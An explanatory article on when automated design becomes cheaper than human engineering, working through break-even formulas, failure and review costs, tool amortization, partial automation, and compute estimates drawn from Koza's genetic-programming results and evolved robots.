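# When computing makes machine design cheaper than human design: the economic crossover and AI timelines

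## The idea of a crossover and where it comes from

In automated design, a computer produces a design from a stated goal, and people do little or none of the designing. Engineers have used it to design antennas, electrical circuits, lenses, chemical plants and software. The economic crossover is the point at which machine design becomes cheaper than human design of the same quality, counting all costs. These include computing and residual human work, which is the time people still spend specifying the problem, checking the answer and correcting it.

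The literature has no standard estimate under this name, and the relevant work is spread across evolutionary computing, robotics, the economics of automation and AI forecasting. Forecasters are interested in the crossover because of its possible link to transformative AI, meaning AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Engineers' time limits how many new machines and processes a society can develop, so making design much cheaper could speed up technological progress generally. Chips and AI software also have to be designed, and making that work cheaper could bring more capable AI sooner.

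### The design loop

Automated design usually runs as a loop. The computer proposes a candidate, evaluates it (usually in a simulator) and uses the result to propose the next one.

A filter circuit shows this at small scale. A low-pass filter lets the slow oscillations in a signal through and holds back the fast ones. An engineer would put inductors, which resist fast oscillations, in line between input and output, and connect capacitors, which conduct them, between that line and ground. In October 1995, John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, had a computer design a low-pass filter starting from unconnected parts.

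A person first lists the permitted components and writes a score, such as how closely a circuit's output matches the wanted output at each of many frequencies. The program then generates a population of random circuits, and a simulator calculates how each would behave. Almost all are useless. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, observes that the best member of a first generation often has only a few working parts. For example, a single capacitor to ground weakens the high frequencies slightly, which is enough to outscore the rest. The program keeps the better circuits, makes small random changes to some (mutation) and joins pieces of two into a new one (recombination). It then simulates and scores the offspring and repeats the process. Over many generations, more parts end up in useful places, with values that work well together. According to Popular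 Science's *John Koza Has Built an Invention Machine*, when Koza drew his finished circuit for a colleague, the colleague recognized it as a low-pass filter, and Koza learned that somebody had already patented it.

An evolutionary search is a loop that keeps the better candidates and varies or recombines them over many generations. Alan Turing suggested the idea in 1948, though without a population or recombination, and John Holland formalized both in a 1975 book. The method can also be used to design physical objects. With Autodesk's Dreamcatcher software, the subject of O'Reilly's *Artificial intelligence and the future of design*, a designer who wants a chair specifies the seat height, the load it must bear and a goal such as minimum weight, and the software searches for designs that fit. The loop doesn't have to be evolutionary. An AI agent, a language model that works through a task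 in many steps using tools such as simulators and compilers, can use the result of one test to write the next candidate directly.

For most of the results Koza collected, the simulators used most of the computer time, so the computing cost of a design is roughly the number of evaluations multiplied by the cost of each. Someone also has to decide when to stop the search. Lemley, in *Machines that Think*, describes a Scottish whisky company that used evolutionary search to plan the weekly movement of its casks, with one employee instead of the previous five. The plans settled after about 200 generations. Akeel Al-Attar, who made the software, told Lemley that many more hours of computing will sometimes add half a percent, but "at that point, it's not worth it." Higher quality therefore costs more, and a cost comparison means little unless the machine and the engineer are held to the same standard.

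### Why the date looks forecastable

The crossover looks easier to forecast than most technological events because the price of computing has fallen for decades while the cost of engineers has not. Poleg's *The Price of Compute Collapsed. The Price of Labor Didn’t* compares the price of the best available computing hardware since 2010 with an official US index of what employers pay for labor. Hardware prices have collapsed, while labor has become more expensive. If a design needs a fixed number of simulations, its cost falls with the price of computing while the cost of an engineer stays the same or rises, and the crossover date can be found by extending the two trends until they meet.

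A lot hangs on that supposition. Poleg warns that a unit of computing and an hour of labor are not equivalent in the tasks they accomplish, and that the gap between the curves does not measure whether machines can replace workers. The machine's side of the comparison also contains some human labor. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, capture this with a rule for a single task that takes a person one hour. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *p* the price of a unit of computing, *k* the computing the task requires (failed attempts included), *γ* the efficiency of the AI, and *v* the hours of human review and correction per acceptable result. A firm gives the task to the machine when

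*p·k/γ + w·v ≤ w*

Cheaper computing reduces only the first term. If checking and correcting take as long as doing the job, *v* equals 1 and even free computing would save no money.

### One task, one field, the whole economy

"The crossover" can refer to a single task, an entire engineering field, or design work across the economy, and people can easily mistake evidence about one for proof about another.

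Crossovers have already happened for single tasks. *When AI Bends Metal* (2025) examines one step in designing sheet-metal parts, choosing which parameters to try next in a forming simulation. With expert labor at an assumed $70 an hour, giving that step to an AI model cut the total cost by about 92% for a seat shell, 79% for a longitudinal beam and 62% for a roof component. The seat shell needed only 4 iterations. At 50 iterations, the AI model cost about 5% more than the expert for the same part, but about 21% less than an inexperienced user at $25 an hour, who cost more than the expert despite the lower wage. Even for one step in the design of one part, whether the machine is cheaper depends on the number of iterations and the experience of the person it is compared with.

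A field contains many such tasks, which need different amounts of computing. In Esposito and Zhang's model, as computing gets cheaper, machines gradually take over the tasks, starting with those that need the least computing. One could reasonably say that a field has crossed over when the whole job, from the client's wishes to a design that somebody is willing to sign for, costs less by machine. That is much harder to show. *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) documents a run in which AI agents took a chemical plant design through its concept and engineering stages for $255.31 in language model fees. The figure leaves out human expertise, infrastructure and independent review, and the paper states that it is not evidence of productivity compared with an engineering team.

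The economy-wide crossover is the vaguest of all, and it bears most directly on transformative AI. The essay *Toward deep automation* gives a reason to care about it: high-throughput production may need many specialized machines, designing them can be a costly bottleneck, and generative models could begin to ease it. But Koza holds that evolutionary search is most productive where good simulators exist to measure the candidates. Plenty of design work has no such simulators, so a forecaster can conclude very little about the economy from savings on a seat shell.

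### "As good as" and "cheaper than"

People also confuse the quality of a machine's design with the cost of producing it. Researchers in Koza's field adopted "human-competitive" as a mark of success, and he lists eight ways a result can qualify. For example, it might reproduce or improve on a patented invention, merit publication as new science regardless of whether a machine produced it, or compete successfully with people in a regulated contest. By 2010 he had counted 76 such results. None of the eight criteria includes cost. One eyepiece that Koza's system evolved had a field of view 10 degrees wider than the 55 degrees of a patented rival, and it would qualify however much computer time and electricity it took. Koza used 1,000 computers, and Popular Science put the electricity bill at more than $3,000 a month.

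Some recent evidence shows the opposite pattern, with machine design cheaper than human design but not quite as good. On eight building-engineering tasks in the benchmark *Buildrix* (2026), AI agents scored 78 on average and engineers scored 84. The agents succeeded in 79% of their runs, while the engineers always succeeded. An agent's run cost $0.58 on average. The engineers reported spending 8 to 160 working hours per task, which at any professional wage costs at least hundreds of times as much. Whether this amounts to a crossover depends on the cost of finding the roughly one in five runs that failed and bringing the others up to the engineers' standard, which the $0.58 does not cover.

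A machine can also be capable enough and still too expensive. Keith Lee, a professor of AI and finance at the Swiss Institute of Artificial Intelligence, told Fortune (2026) that hardware and energy costs had kept AI less cost-efficient than human labor, which he called "a short-term mismatch." Lee was speaking about AI spending in general, not design, so his remark is at most a caution against assuming that the machine is always cheaper.

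### Origins

The economic argument goes back at least to 2000. In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) observed that teams of engineers still designed robots laboriously and at considerable expense. Only mass production could absorb that expense, which limited robots to toys, weapons and industrial systems such as cash machines. Jordan Pollack, a computer scientist at Brandeis University, said in remarks carried by HPCwire that a simple robot vacuum cleaner could cost millions to develop and sell for $5,000, and that the same money could hire a minimum-wage worker with a $100 manual vacuum. He proposed replacing the engineers with a computer that would evolve robot designs for another machine to make.

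The experiment began with 200 robots that had no parts. The program added, altered and removed bars, actuators that lengthen and shorten a bar, and artificial neurons to drive them. It scored each robot by how far its center of mass traveled in simulation over 12 cycles of the neural network. It relied on mutation alone, and several tens of generations typically passed before any robot moved. After 300 to 600 generations, or roughly 100,000 evaluations, a rapid-prototyping machine printed three of the winners in plastic, taking 12 to 22 hours for each. People had to specify the parts and physics for the simulator before the run and snap the motors into the printed robots afterward.

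One of the three, a tetrahedron, crawled 38.4 cm after correction for its reduced size, compared with 38.5 cm in simulation. The other two crawled much less far than in simulation, 22.5 cm instead of 59.6 cm and 23.4 cm instead of 85.1 cm, because their limbs slipped on the floor and the simulator modeled friction unrealistically.

This is suggestive but incomplete as economic evidence. Lipson and Pollack acknowledged that their machines were fairly simple compared with the products of human engineering teams, and they counted evaluations, not dollars. In *Three Generations of Automatically Designed Robots*, Pollack, Lipson and colleagues (2001) blamed a "stasis" in robot development on the difficulty of designing, building and controlling robots. In *Computer Creativity in the Automatic Design of Robots*, Pollack, Hornby and colleagues (2003) described automatic design "at a low cost." Yet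 a 2014 keynote talk at a conference on evolvable systems, which the speaker recounts in Robohub's *Robot bodies and how to evolve them*, was about why the evolution of real robot bodies had made so little progress in 15 years. Computing had become far cheaper over that time, so its price was probably not what held evolved robots back.

Koza linked automated invention to the price of computing through Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power. He expected a fixed computation to take about 1% as much computer time after a decade. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, brought automated engineering into the debate over AI timelines in 2021, as part of a thought experiment about having vastly more computing power. Pollack, Koza and Kokotajlo each worked on part of the estimate, but none gave a standard date for the crossover.

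The closest thing to a dated crossover is a comparison between the cost of machines and the cost of human brains. The roboticist Hans Moravec, quoted in Grace (2015), held that machines with human-like performance would make economic sense "only when they cost less than humans," perhaps when a machine brain cost about $1,000. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, estimated a similar threshold. At very roughly $100 an hour, three years of round-the-clock human work comes to $2.6 million, so hardware competes with a brain once a dollar buys between 4 billion and 130 billion floating-point operations per second. Cheap hardware in 2017 already offered 0.3 billion to 30 billion per dollar. The ranges overlapped, but the calculation assumes software that uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does, and no such software existed in 2017.

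## The break-even calculation

Nobody has to estimate what a brain costs to find the crossover for a single design job. It's enough to compare two bills, one for the engineers and one for the machine. The engineers' bill is

human cost = *h·w*

where *h* is the number of hours they need and *w* is what an hour costs their employer. The machine's bill has more parts:

machine cost = *n·c·p + r·w + L + F*

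Here *n* is the number of evaluations, *c* the computation each one takes and *p* the price of a unit of computation. The remaining human work takes *r* hours, *L* is the cost of software licences and *F* is the expected cost of failures. The job breaks even when machine design and human design cost the same.

The computing term is a product of three factors, so halving any one of them halves the term. A simulator that runs twice as fast therefore saves as much as a chip at half the price. Engineers need software too, so *L* should include only the licences the machine needs beyond theirs. Because the wage is part of both costs, a raise for engineers makes the machine more attractive only if *r* is smaller than *h*, and the closer the two are, the less difference the raise makes.

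*EULER* (2026), which tests a system of AI agents for mathematical discovery, calculates costs in roughly this way. It adds the cost of computing to the cost of expert time, at $200 an hour, and divides the median total per task by the share of tasks that end in a verified result. On this measure, the full system cost 1.12 times as much as a simpler direct search. The ratio was 1.03 with experts at $100 an hour and 1.21 at $400. This suggests that the system's extra cost is mainly for human time, so cheaper chips would do little to reduce it.

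### What failures cost

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest treatment of failure. If one attempt costs *C* and succeeds with probability *s*, a user who keeps trying needs 1/*s* attempts on average, so a correct result costs *C/s* on average. The *Buildrix* agents, at $0.58 a run and a 79% success rate, would come to about $0.73 per success if all the tasks were equally hard. If a machine never succeeds, the cost is infinite, however little each attempt costs. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that misreads a specification once may well misread it again, and then retrying costs more than *C/s*.

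Someone also has to check whether each attempt succeeded. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) includes this human check and limits the number of retries. It prices a check at $0.10 and an answer written by a person at $1. If a check costs *V* and the user retries until an attempt passes, a correct result costs (*C + V*)/*s*. At those prices, a system that succeeds less than one time in ten costs more than the person even if computing is free, because the checks alone cost more than $1 per correct answer.

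A user might instead give up after one failure and hand the job to a person at cost *H*. The expected cost is then *C + V* + (1 − *s*)*H*. This is less than *H* exactly when (*C + V*)/*s* is less than *H*, so the decision to try the machine is the same under both policies, although the savings differ.

Failures that nobody catches in time are more serious, because they forfeit the value of the job as well as the money spent on the attempt. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of real jobs from the labor market, compares AI alone, AI with human help and a person alone by their expected net value, which depends on the chance of success, the value of the job and the cost. AI alone does best on low-value jobs. As the value rises, AI with human help becomes the best option, and then the person alone. Any two options break even when the value of the job equals the difference in their costs divided by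 the difference in their success rates. Suppose a machine gets a design right 80% of the time for $50,000, an engineer always gets it right for $75,000, and there is time for only one attempt. The engineer is the better choice for any design worth more than $125,000. Many engineering designs are worth far more than they cost to produce, so a modest failure rate can outweigh a large saving on the design work.

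### The cutoff for a task

Leaving licences and uncaught failures aside, and dividing both bills by *h*, gives the rule from Esposito and Zhang that the previous section introduced, *p·k/γ + w·v ≤ w*. Solving it for *k* gives a cutoff:

*k\* = γ*(1 − *v*)*w/p*

As before, *k* is the computation a task requires and *v* is the time people spend on review and correction, both per hour of human work replaced, and *γ* is the efficiency of the AI. So *v* equals *r/h* in the bills above. A firm gives every task whose *k* is below *k\** to the machine and the rest to people.

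Doubling the efficiency or the wage doubles the cutoff, and so does halving the price of computing. Reducing review time, *v*, has a larger effect when *v* is high. Cutting *v* from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the cutoff by only an eighth, while cutting it from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles the cutoff. When *v* reaches 1, the cutoff is zero. In a field where people still redo most of the machine's work, a small improvement in reliability can therefore raise the cutoff as much as years of falling prices.

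The number of tasks that a higher cutoff adds depends on how their requirements are distributed. In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, *v* is 0.20, *k* is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and machines start with 20% of the tasks, which puts the cutoff at 0.4. If prices didn't change, a 50% gain in efficiency would raise the cutoff to 0.6 and the machines' share to 30%. In the full model, greater use of machines pushes up the price of computing, which lowers the cutoff.

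These values are assumed, not measured, and a different distribution of *k* gives a different path. With *k* spread evenly, each halving of the price doubles the machines' share until no tasks are left. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, the share of tasks that AI can do depends instead on the logarithm of effective computing. Each doubling of effective computing adds the same number of percentage points, so automation proceeds at a steadier pace.

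*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) notes that people who can check machine work may earn more as they become scarce. If reviewers earn *w′* instead of *w*, the cutoff becomes *γ*(*w − v·w′*)/*p*. If *w′* is twice *w*, the cutoff falls to zero once *v* reaches one half, which rules out automation.

Over a longer period, wages may follow the price of computing. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) describes a growth model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI can do any human task given enough computation, and wages converge to the computing cost of replicating a person's work. *w* and *p* would then fall together, and changes in them would no longer raise the cutoff. The model describes a whole economy after very advanced AI, so for one design job in the next few years, it is reasonable to treat the wage as independent of chip prices.

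### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A design takes engineers five person-months at $15,000 a month, which costs $75,000. An evolutionary search for a design of the same quality makes 100,000 evaluations, about as many as Lipson and Pollack's robots needed. Each evaluation takes one hour on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does much of today's heavy computation. At $2 per GPU-hour, the computing costs $200,000. An engineer also spends one person-month specifying the problem and checking the result, which adds $15,000. The automated design therefore costs $215,000, nearly three times as much as the engineers' design.

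Suppose only the price of computing changes. The engineers would have cost $75,000 and the residual work costs $15,000, which leaves $60,000 for computing. To break even, the price of a GPU-hour must fall from $2 to $0.60. That is a factor of 3.33, or 1.74 halvings, which takes about 4.3 years if the price halves every 2.5 years.

The cutoff gives the same answer. One month of residual work replaces five months of design work, so *v* is 0.2. For each person-month replaced, the firm can afford 0.8 × $15,000 / $2, or 6,000 GPU-hours, but the search needs 20,000, which is 3.33 times as many. A simulator 3.33 times as fast would bring the crossover immediately at current prices.

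If the residual work of checking and correcting took five person-months in this example, it would cost $75,000, as much as the engineers' whole bill. The machine could then not be cheaper at any price of computing, and would break even only if computing were free.

### From a price trend to a date

The same reasoning gives a general formula for the date. Let *C₀* be what the computing costs now and *T* the time in which that cost halves. Let *B* be the computing budget, meaning the human bill minus everything on the machine's bill except computing. After *t* years the computing costs *C₀* × 2^(−*t/T*). Setting this equal to *B* and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

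*t = T* × log₂(*C₀/B*)

A negative answer means the crossover has already happened. As *B* approaches zero, the crossover date moves further away without limit, and if *B* is zero, there is no crossover date.

Grace used a version of this formula in 2015. On Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, equivalent hardware then cost about a thirtieth as much as a person paid $100 an hour. She took this thirtyfold difference, about 1.5 orders of magnitude, to represent six years of progress, so hardware would have become cheaper than the person in about 2009. No robot revolution followed, but Grace had made the result conditional on hardware mattering much more than software.

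The table changes one assumption of the worked example at a time.

| Change to the example | Computing cost now | Computing budget | Years to break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $60,000 | 4.3 |
| Two person-months of residual work | $200,000 | $45,000 | 5.4 |
| Four person-months of residual work | $200,000 | $15,000 | 9.3 |
| Five person-months of residual work | $200,000 | $0 | never |
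| $10,000 in extra licences | $200,000 | $50,000 | 5.0 |
| One search in five fails and is rerun | $250,000 | $60,000 | 5.1 |
| Ten times the computation | $2,000,000 | $60,000 | 12.6 |
| A tenth of the computation | $20,000 | $60,000 | 4.0 years ago |
| Price halves every 1.2 years | $200,000 | $60,000 | 2.1 |
| Price halves every 4.8 years | $200,000 | $60,000 | 8.3 |

An error of a factor of ten in the computation needed moves the crossover date by log₂(10), or 3.32, halvings. With a halving time of 2.5 years, that is 8.3 years in either direction, so a forecaster who knows the requirement only to within a factor of ten each way can't say whether the crossover happened four years ago or is more than 12 years away. Errors this large are easy to make when estimating the number of evaluations and the computation each one takes, but unlikely when estimating an engineer's pay.

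Estimates of the brain's computing power are much less precise. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* gives a range of 10^13.5 to 10^25 floating-point operations per second, which put the price of equivalent hardware somewhere between $2 an hour and $700 billion an hour. Even if prices fell tenfold every four years, that spread of 11.5 orders of magnitude would leave 46 years between the earliest and latest dates at which the hardware could reach a given price. The computing needed for a design search is easier to estimate, because an engineer can time the simulator and run a small version of the search.

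The break-even date also depends on how quickly hardware prices halve. AI Impacts estimated that prices had recently fallen tenfold every 10 to 16 years (a halving time of 3.0 to 4.8 years), compared with every four years over the longer term (a halving time of 1.2 years). According to AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom extrapolated retail prices to predict that a $1 million project could buy enough hardware for a brain between 2019 and 2044. Extrapolating supercomputer prices instead gave a range of 2042 to 2087.

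*T* should reflect the fall in the whole computing bill, including the part due to better software. If, every 2.5 years, better algorithms halve the computation a design needs and cheaper chips halve the price of that computation, the wait in the example drops from 4.3 years to 2.2. For language models, the combined decline has been much faster. Erol and colleagues found that the lowest expected cost of a correct answer to complex quantitative problems roughly halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025, mainly because of better models. Rising wages also shorten the wait, but by less. If engineers' wages grew by 3% a year, the computing budget would grow with them, and the wait would drop from 4.3 years to 3.9.

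### Paying for the tool

The cost of machine design so far covers a single design and leaves out developing the software, a cost that firms can spread over many designs. If a tool costs *D* to develop and saves *S* on each design, it pays off after *D/S* designs. A $600,000 tool that saves $30,000 per design pays off after 20 designs.

The date formula can include this cost. A firm that expects to make only 20 designs must add $30,000 to the machine's cost per design. In the worked example, this cuts the computing budget from $60,000 to $30,000 and delays break-even from 4.3 years to 6.8. Later savings are also worth less. At four designs a year and a discount rate of 10%, the tool takes a little over seven years, or about 29 designs, to repay its cost, and it may be obsolete by then.

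Topology optimization provides measured cases. These programs decide where to put material so that a structure is, for example, as stiff as possible for a given amount of it. A conventional program improves each design step by step. A neural network can learn from finished designs and then produce new ones quickly, but someone must first generate the examples and train it. *On the use of Artificial Neural Networks in Topology Optimisation* (2022) calculated that one such network would have to produce at least 333,001 designs before it saved any time overall. *Optimize Any Topology* (2025) put the break-even point for its more general model at about 2.32 million uses. Generating the data for that model took 168 days of computing on an H100, a data-center GPU, and the final training run took another 16.

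The break-even point depends heavily on how good the conventional program is. The published timings for Optimize Any Topology imply that it is 134 times as fast as the conventional method on a fine grid. Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, ran both methods on one workstation, gave the conventional method an efficient implementation and stopped timing it once its design was at least as stiff as the model's. The model was then only 1.5 to 3.5 times as fast. They estimate that it would have to be used up to 5.3 million times on the fine grid, or up to 24.7 million times on a coarser one, to save as much computing as it took to create.

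In some comparisons, no number of uses is enough to break even. *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers* (Afifi, 2026) applies the break-even calculation to the energy used to plan delivery routes. Neural solvers could recover their training energy when compared with long conventional searches. But shorter conventional searches also met the quality requirement and used less energy than the neural solvers, even without counting training.

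A trained tool can break even after fewer designs when the problem is harder. In *Real-time design of architectural structures with differentiable mechanics and neural networks* (2024), the number of designs needed to justify training fell by a factor of three each time the number of bars in the structure doubled.

The break-even counts look forbidding because these studies all compare one machine with another. At the example's $2 per GPU-hour, the 184 GPU-days behind Optimize Any Topology would cost about $8,800. Spread over 2.32 million designs, that is less than half a cent each, because a conventional program costs so little to run. If a tool with the same computing cost replaced engineers who cost $15,000 a month each, it would recover that cost after saving about 100 hours of their work. Developers' salaries can easily exceed the computing cost. *EULER* reports 552 person-hours of one-time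 development work, separately from its cost per task, which comes to $110,400 at its rate of $200 an hour.

Far more work is worth automating when firms share a tool. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) modeled 420 tasks that involve looking at things, such as inspecting vehicles, and estimated what share of the pay for the visual part of this work would be worth automating. With the same technology and wages, the share was 10.8% if each firm had to develop its own system and 96.7% if all the firms in a narrowly defined industry shared one. A design task that only a few firms perform may therefore stay with engineers long after a common task with the same computing requirement has been automated.

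### Speed and quality

A machine can be worth choosing even while it costs more than human designers, if it delivers sooner or designs something better. The comparison should subtract the value of these benefits from the machine's cost.

In the worked example, the machine costs $140,000 more than the engineers. Suppose a single engineer would need five months, while the search, using about 140 GPUs at once, can run during the one month of residual work. The client then gets the design four months earlier. If each month is worth $35,000 in extra profit, the machine breaks even today instead of in 4.3 years. For a product with a short life on the market, the time saved can easily matter more than the design budget.

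Optimize Any Topology makes the related objection that break-even counts leave out the value of giving fast optimization to people without large computers, who can then explore more designs. That benefit is real, but a firm has to put a price on it before including it in the calculation.

Better quality works the same way, except that its value grows with the number of units sold. If the search finds a part that costs $1 less to make, a production run of 140,000 units covers the machine's extra cost. For a one-off structure, the same percentage improvement might be worth very little.

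Li and colleagues leave this benefit out and count only savings on labor. They argue that accuracy becomes so expensive at the top end that a system equal to a person will nearly always be worth building before a better one is. This is plausible for reading images, where people already set the standard and exceeding it is often worth little, but less convincing for mass-produced parts, where a slightly better design can justify spending a great deal on computing.

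### Why partial automation can be cheaper

The worked example offers a choice between engineers and a full search, but a firm can also let the machine do part of the job. Li and colleagues treat the degree of automation as something the firm chooses. If *H* is the cost of doing a task entirely by hand, their cost equation amounts to

cost = *H* × [1 − *δ·r*(*a*)] + *κ*(*a*)

where *a* is the accuracy of the AI system, *δ* is the share of the task that the technology could take over, *r*(*a*) is the fraction of the labor in that share that it saves at accuracy *a*, and *κ*(*a*) is the cost of building and running it. (This *r* is a fraction, not the hours of residual work above.) More accuracy saves more labor but costs more, and the cost rises ever more steeply. The firm should keep improving the system until the next gain in accuracy costs as much as the labor it saves. If that point comes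 before the system can do its share alone, people finish the work. A radiology system might sort normal scans from abnormal ones, for example, and leave the detailed diagnosis to a doctor.

To measure how steeply costs rise as a system replaces more labor, Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of task difficulty, data and model size, and fitted a curve to the results. For a task with two possible answers, a small system replaces 80% of the labor and a medium one 91%. The medium system uses four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times as large. Training computation is proportional to steps times model size, so the extra 11 percentage points require about 100 times as much computation. With 500 possible answers, moving from the small system to the medium one raises the share of labor replaced from 35% to 75%, so returns diminish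 later on harder tasks.

These percentages rest on the assumption that a person's working time is proportional to the uncertainty the machine leaves. Experiments on reaction times give this some support. The assumption is harder to justify for engineering, where someone who takes over a half-finished design may first have to work out why the machine made it that way.

Adding a third option to the worked example, again with illustrative numbers, shows the effect on dates. A rough search takes 10,000 GPU-hours, or $20,000, and leaves three person-months of finishing work, or $45,000, for a total of $65,000. That is already less than the engineers' $75,000. The full search matches the engineers' cost after 4.3 years, but by then the rough search and its finishing work cost only $51,000. Full automation doesn't become the cheapest option until computing has fallen to a sixth of its present price,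 which takes about 6.5 years. A forecaster who compares the full search only with unaided engineers will expect full automation about two years too early.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this mainly for systems that a single firm builds for itself. At that scale, 10.8% of pay is worth automating, with 8.4 percentage points coming from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. When one system serves the whole economy, full automation accounts for 95.8% of the pay and partial automation for about 4%, because so many users share the cost of the last gains in accuracy. Partial automation is likely to last longest in specialized design work, where few customers need the same thing.

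## How much computation a design takes

The computing term in the break-even calculation starts with the number of evaluations, *n*, multiplied by the computation each one takes, *c*. This product is usually the least certain part of the estimate. In the worked example, a tenfold error in the product moved the crossover date by more than eight years. The product varied by a factor of almost 100,000 in the results of Koza's research group alone.

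### What sets the amount

The computation in one evaluation depends on what the simulator models. *Building a Parallel Computer System for $18,000* (Bennett, Koza and colleagues, 1999) reports 23 successful runs of evolutionary search, which averaged 32.8 million evaluations and 1.5 × 10^15 processor clock cycles each. An average evaluation therefore took about 46 million cycles, or 0.6 seconds on the 80 MHz processors that did most of the computing. The hour-long GPU simulations in the worked example each take far more computation.

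The number of evaluations depends partly on the size of the design space, meaning all the designs the program could propose. The largest amplifier in *CRAFT* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) has 53 adjustable values. If each could take only ten settings, there would be 10^53 possible designs. Koza explains that random guessing fails in such a space because a part helps only if it is in the right place and its value suits the other parts. The chance that a random circuit works therefore falls rapidly as circuits grow. If each of ten parts independently had a one-in-ten chance of being right, only one random circuit in 10 billion would work.

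A large space is easier to search if it contains many acceptable designs. Koza's group tried to match the functions of six patented circuits and six patented lens systems. In each set, one result infringed the original patent and the other five performed the same function in a different way. The search could succeed without finding the particular design a person had thought of.

The last factor is how much information each evaluation provides. Evolutionary search gets a single score per candidate, which ranks it against the others but doesn't show which part to change or in which direction. Most changes are therefore guesses, and most evaluations go to designs that don't lead to better ones.

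### Koza's record

Koza's record covers five computer systems over 15 years.

| System | Period | Petacycles a day | Human-competitive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 0.00216 | 0 |
| 64-node Transtech | 1994–1997 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 0.44 | 12 |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 1,000-node Pentium II | 2000–2002 | 30 | 12 |

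Besides meeting the criteria on patents, new science and contests with people, a result could count as human-competitive in five ways. It could match a published scientific result, an entry in an archive that experts maintain, or something that people considered an achievement when it was new. It could also match or beat the latest human solution to a long-standing problem, or solve a problem of indisputable difficulty.

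The problems became harder as the machines became faster. The LISP machine solved only toy problems. The Transtech system produced two human-competitive results, neither of which involved a patent, and the Parsytec system reproduced many inventions from 20th-century patents. On the 1,000-node machine, 80-hour runs of about 100 petacycles (10^17 cycles) matched six circuits patented in 2000 and 2001. A run of 28.8 days, more than eight times as long as the group's typical run, used about 864 petacycles, at 30 petacycles a day, and produced two patentable new inventions. One was a set of rules for tuning a standard type of controller, a device that holds a temperature or speed steady. The other was a group of new controllers that outperformed conventionally tuned ones.

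Koza warned against precise comparisons of computer time between research groups, because they used different chips, operating systems, networks, software and versions of the algorithm. The useful work per cycle also varies considerably between machines. He claimed only a broad correlation between computing power and results. Even that is hard to interpret, because his group used its machines for different lengths of time and changed its methods and choice of problems along the way. The Alpha system, for example, was seven times as fast as the Parsytec but produced 2 results, compared with the Parsytec's 12. The record is good evidence that more computation made harder designs possible, but it does not show how much of the progress came from computation.

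### Testing the forecast

In 2010, Koza predicted that if computing capacity kept doubling every 18 months, the 80-hour computation would take 48 minutes after ten years and 48 seconds after twenty. The second figure should be 29 seconds under his assumption.

A modern chip holds many processors, called cores. At 3 GHz, 10^17 cycles take about 9,300 core-hours, so 1,000 cores would need 9.3 hours. The ten-year forecast was far too optimistic if we compare one old processor with one modern core and count only cycles, but about 11,600 cores could finish in 48 minutes. Evolutionary search divides easily among processors because each evaluation is independent. Bennett and colleagues gave each processor its own subpopulation, let a few candidates migrate between them, and routinely achieved nearly 100% efficiency. Anyone can therefore shorten the run by renting more cores, although finishing in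 29 seconds would take about 1.2 million.

Cost is a better test than elapsed time. At an assumed price of 1 to 5 cents per core-hour, the run costs between $93 and $463. At the worked example's salary of $15,000 a month, $463 would pay for about five hours of an engineer's time. The real cost is probably lower, because a modern core does more per cycle than a Pentium II.

Computing for the simpler designs was already cheap in 1999. Bennett and colleagues priced a ten-node machine, about as fast as the Parsytec system, at $18,134. Spread over three years, the hardware would cost about $58 for an average run of 3.5 days. This leaves out electricity and unsuccessful runs, but they would have to raise the cost many times over to match the pay of an engineer who needed weeks to design the same circuit.

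### Why analog designers kept their jobs

In 2005, McConaghy and Gielen reported in *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD* that industry did not use genetic programming at all to design circuit topologies, which are the choice of components and the connections between them. The two researchers had experience bringing design tools for analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals, into industrial use. Their report suggests that the price of computing was not the only obstacle, because otherwise evolved circuits should have spread quickly.

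Their main explanation was that Koza's circuits met an easier standard. A commercial chip has to work at different temperatures and supply voltages and despite random variations in manufacturing. McConaghy and Gielen therefore assumed that each candidate would need testing under 8 sets of operating conditions, with 10 random samples of manufacturing variation for each. At one minute per simulation, a search through 100 million candidates would take

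10^8 × 8 × 10 × 1 minute ÷ 1,000 machines = 8 million minutes

or about 15 years. Simulating the electrical side effects of the circuit's physical layout could take ten times as long, which brings the total to their figure of 152 years. On 1 GHz machines, that amounts to 4.8 million petacycles, about 48,000 times the computation behind each of Koza's six circuits.

The next table lists the cost of the computation in this estimate and in actual runs by Koza's group. The antenna figure comes from Langdon's genetic programming bibliography.

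| Design | Petacycles | Core-hours at 3 GHz | Cost at 1 to 5 cents per core-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting network for seven items | 0.009 | 0.8 | 1 to 4 cents |
| Low-pass filter | 0.042 | 3.9 | 4 to 19 cents |
| Voltage reference circuit | 11.4 | 1,060 | $11 to $53 |
| Wire antenna | 28 | 2,600 | $26 to $130 |
| Each circuit matching a patent from 2000 or 2001 | 100 | 9,300 | $93 to $463 |
| Two new controller inventions | 864 | 80,000 | $800 to $4,000 |
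| Robust analog circuit (estimate) | 4.8 million | 444 million | $4.4 million to $22 million |

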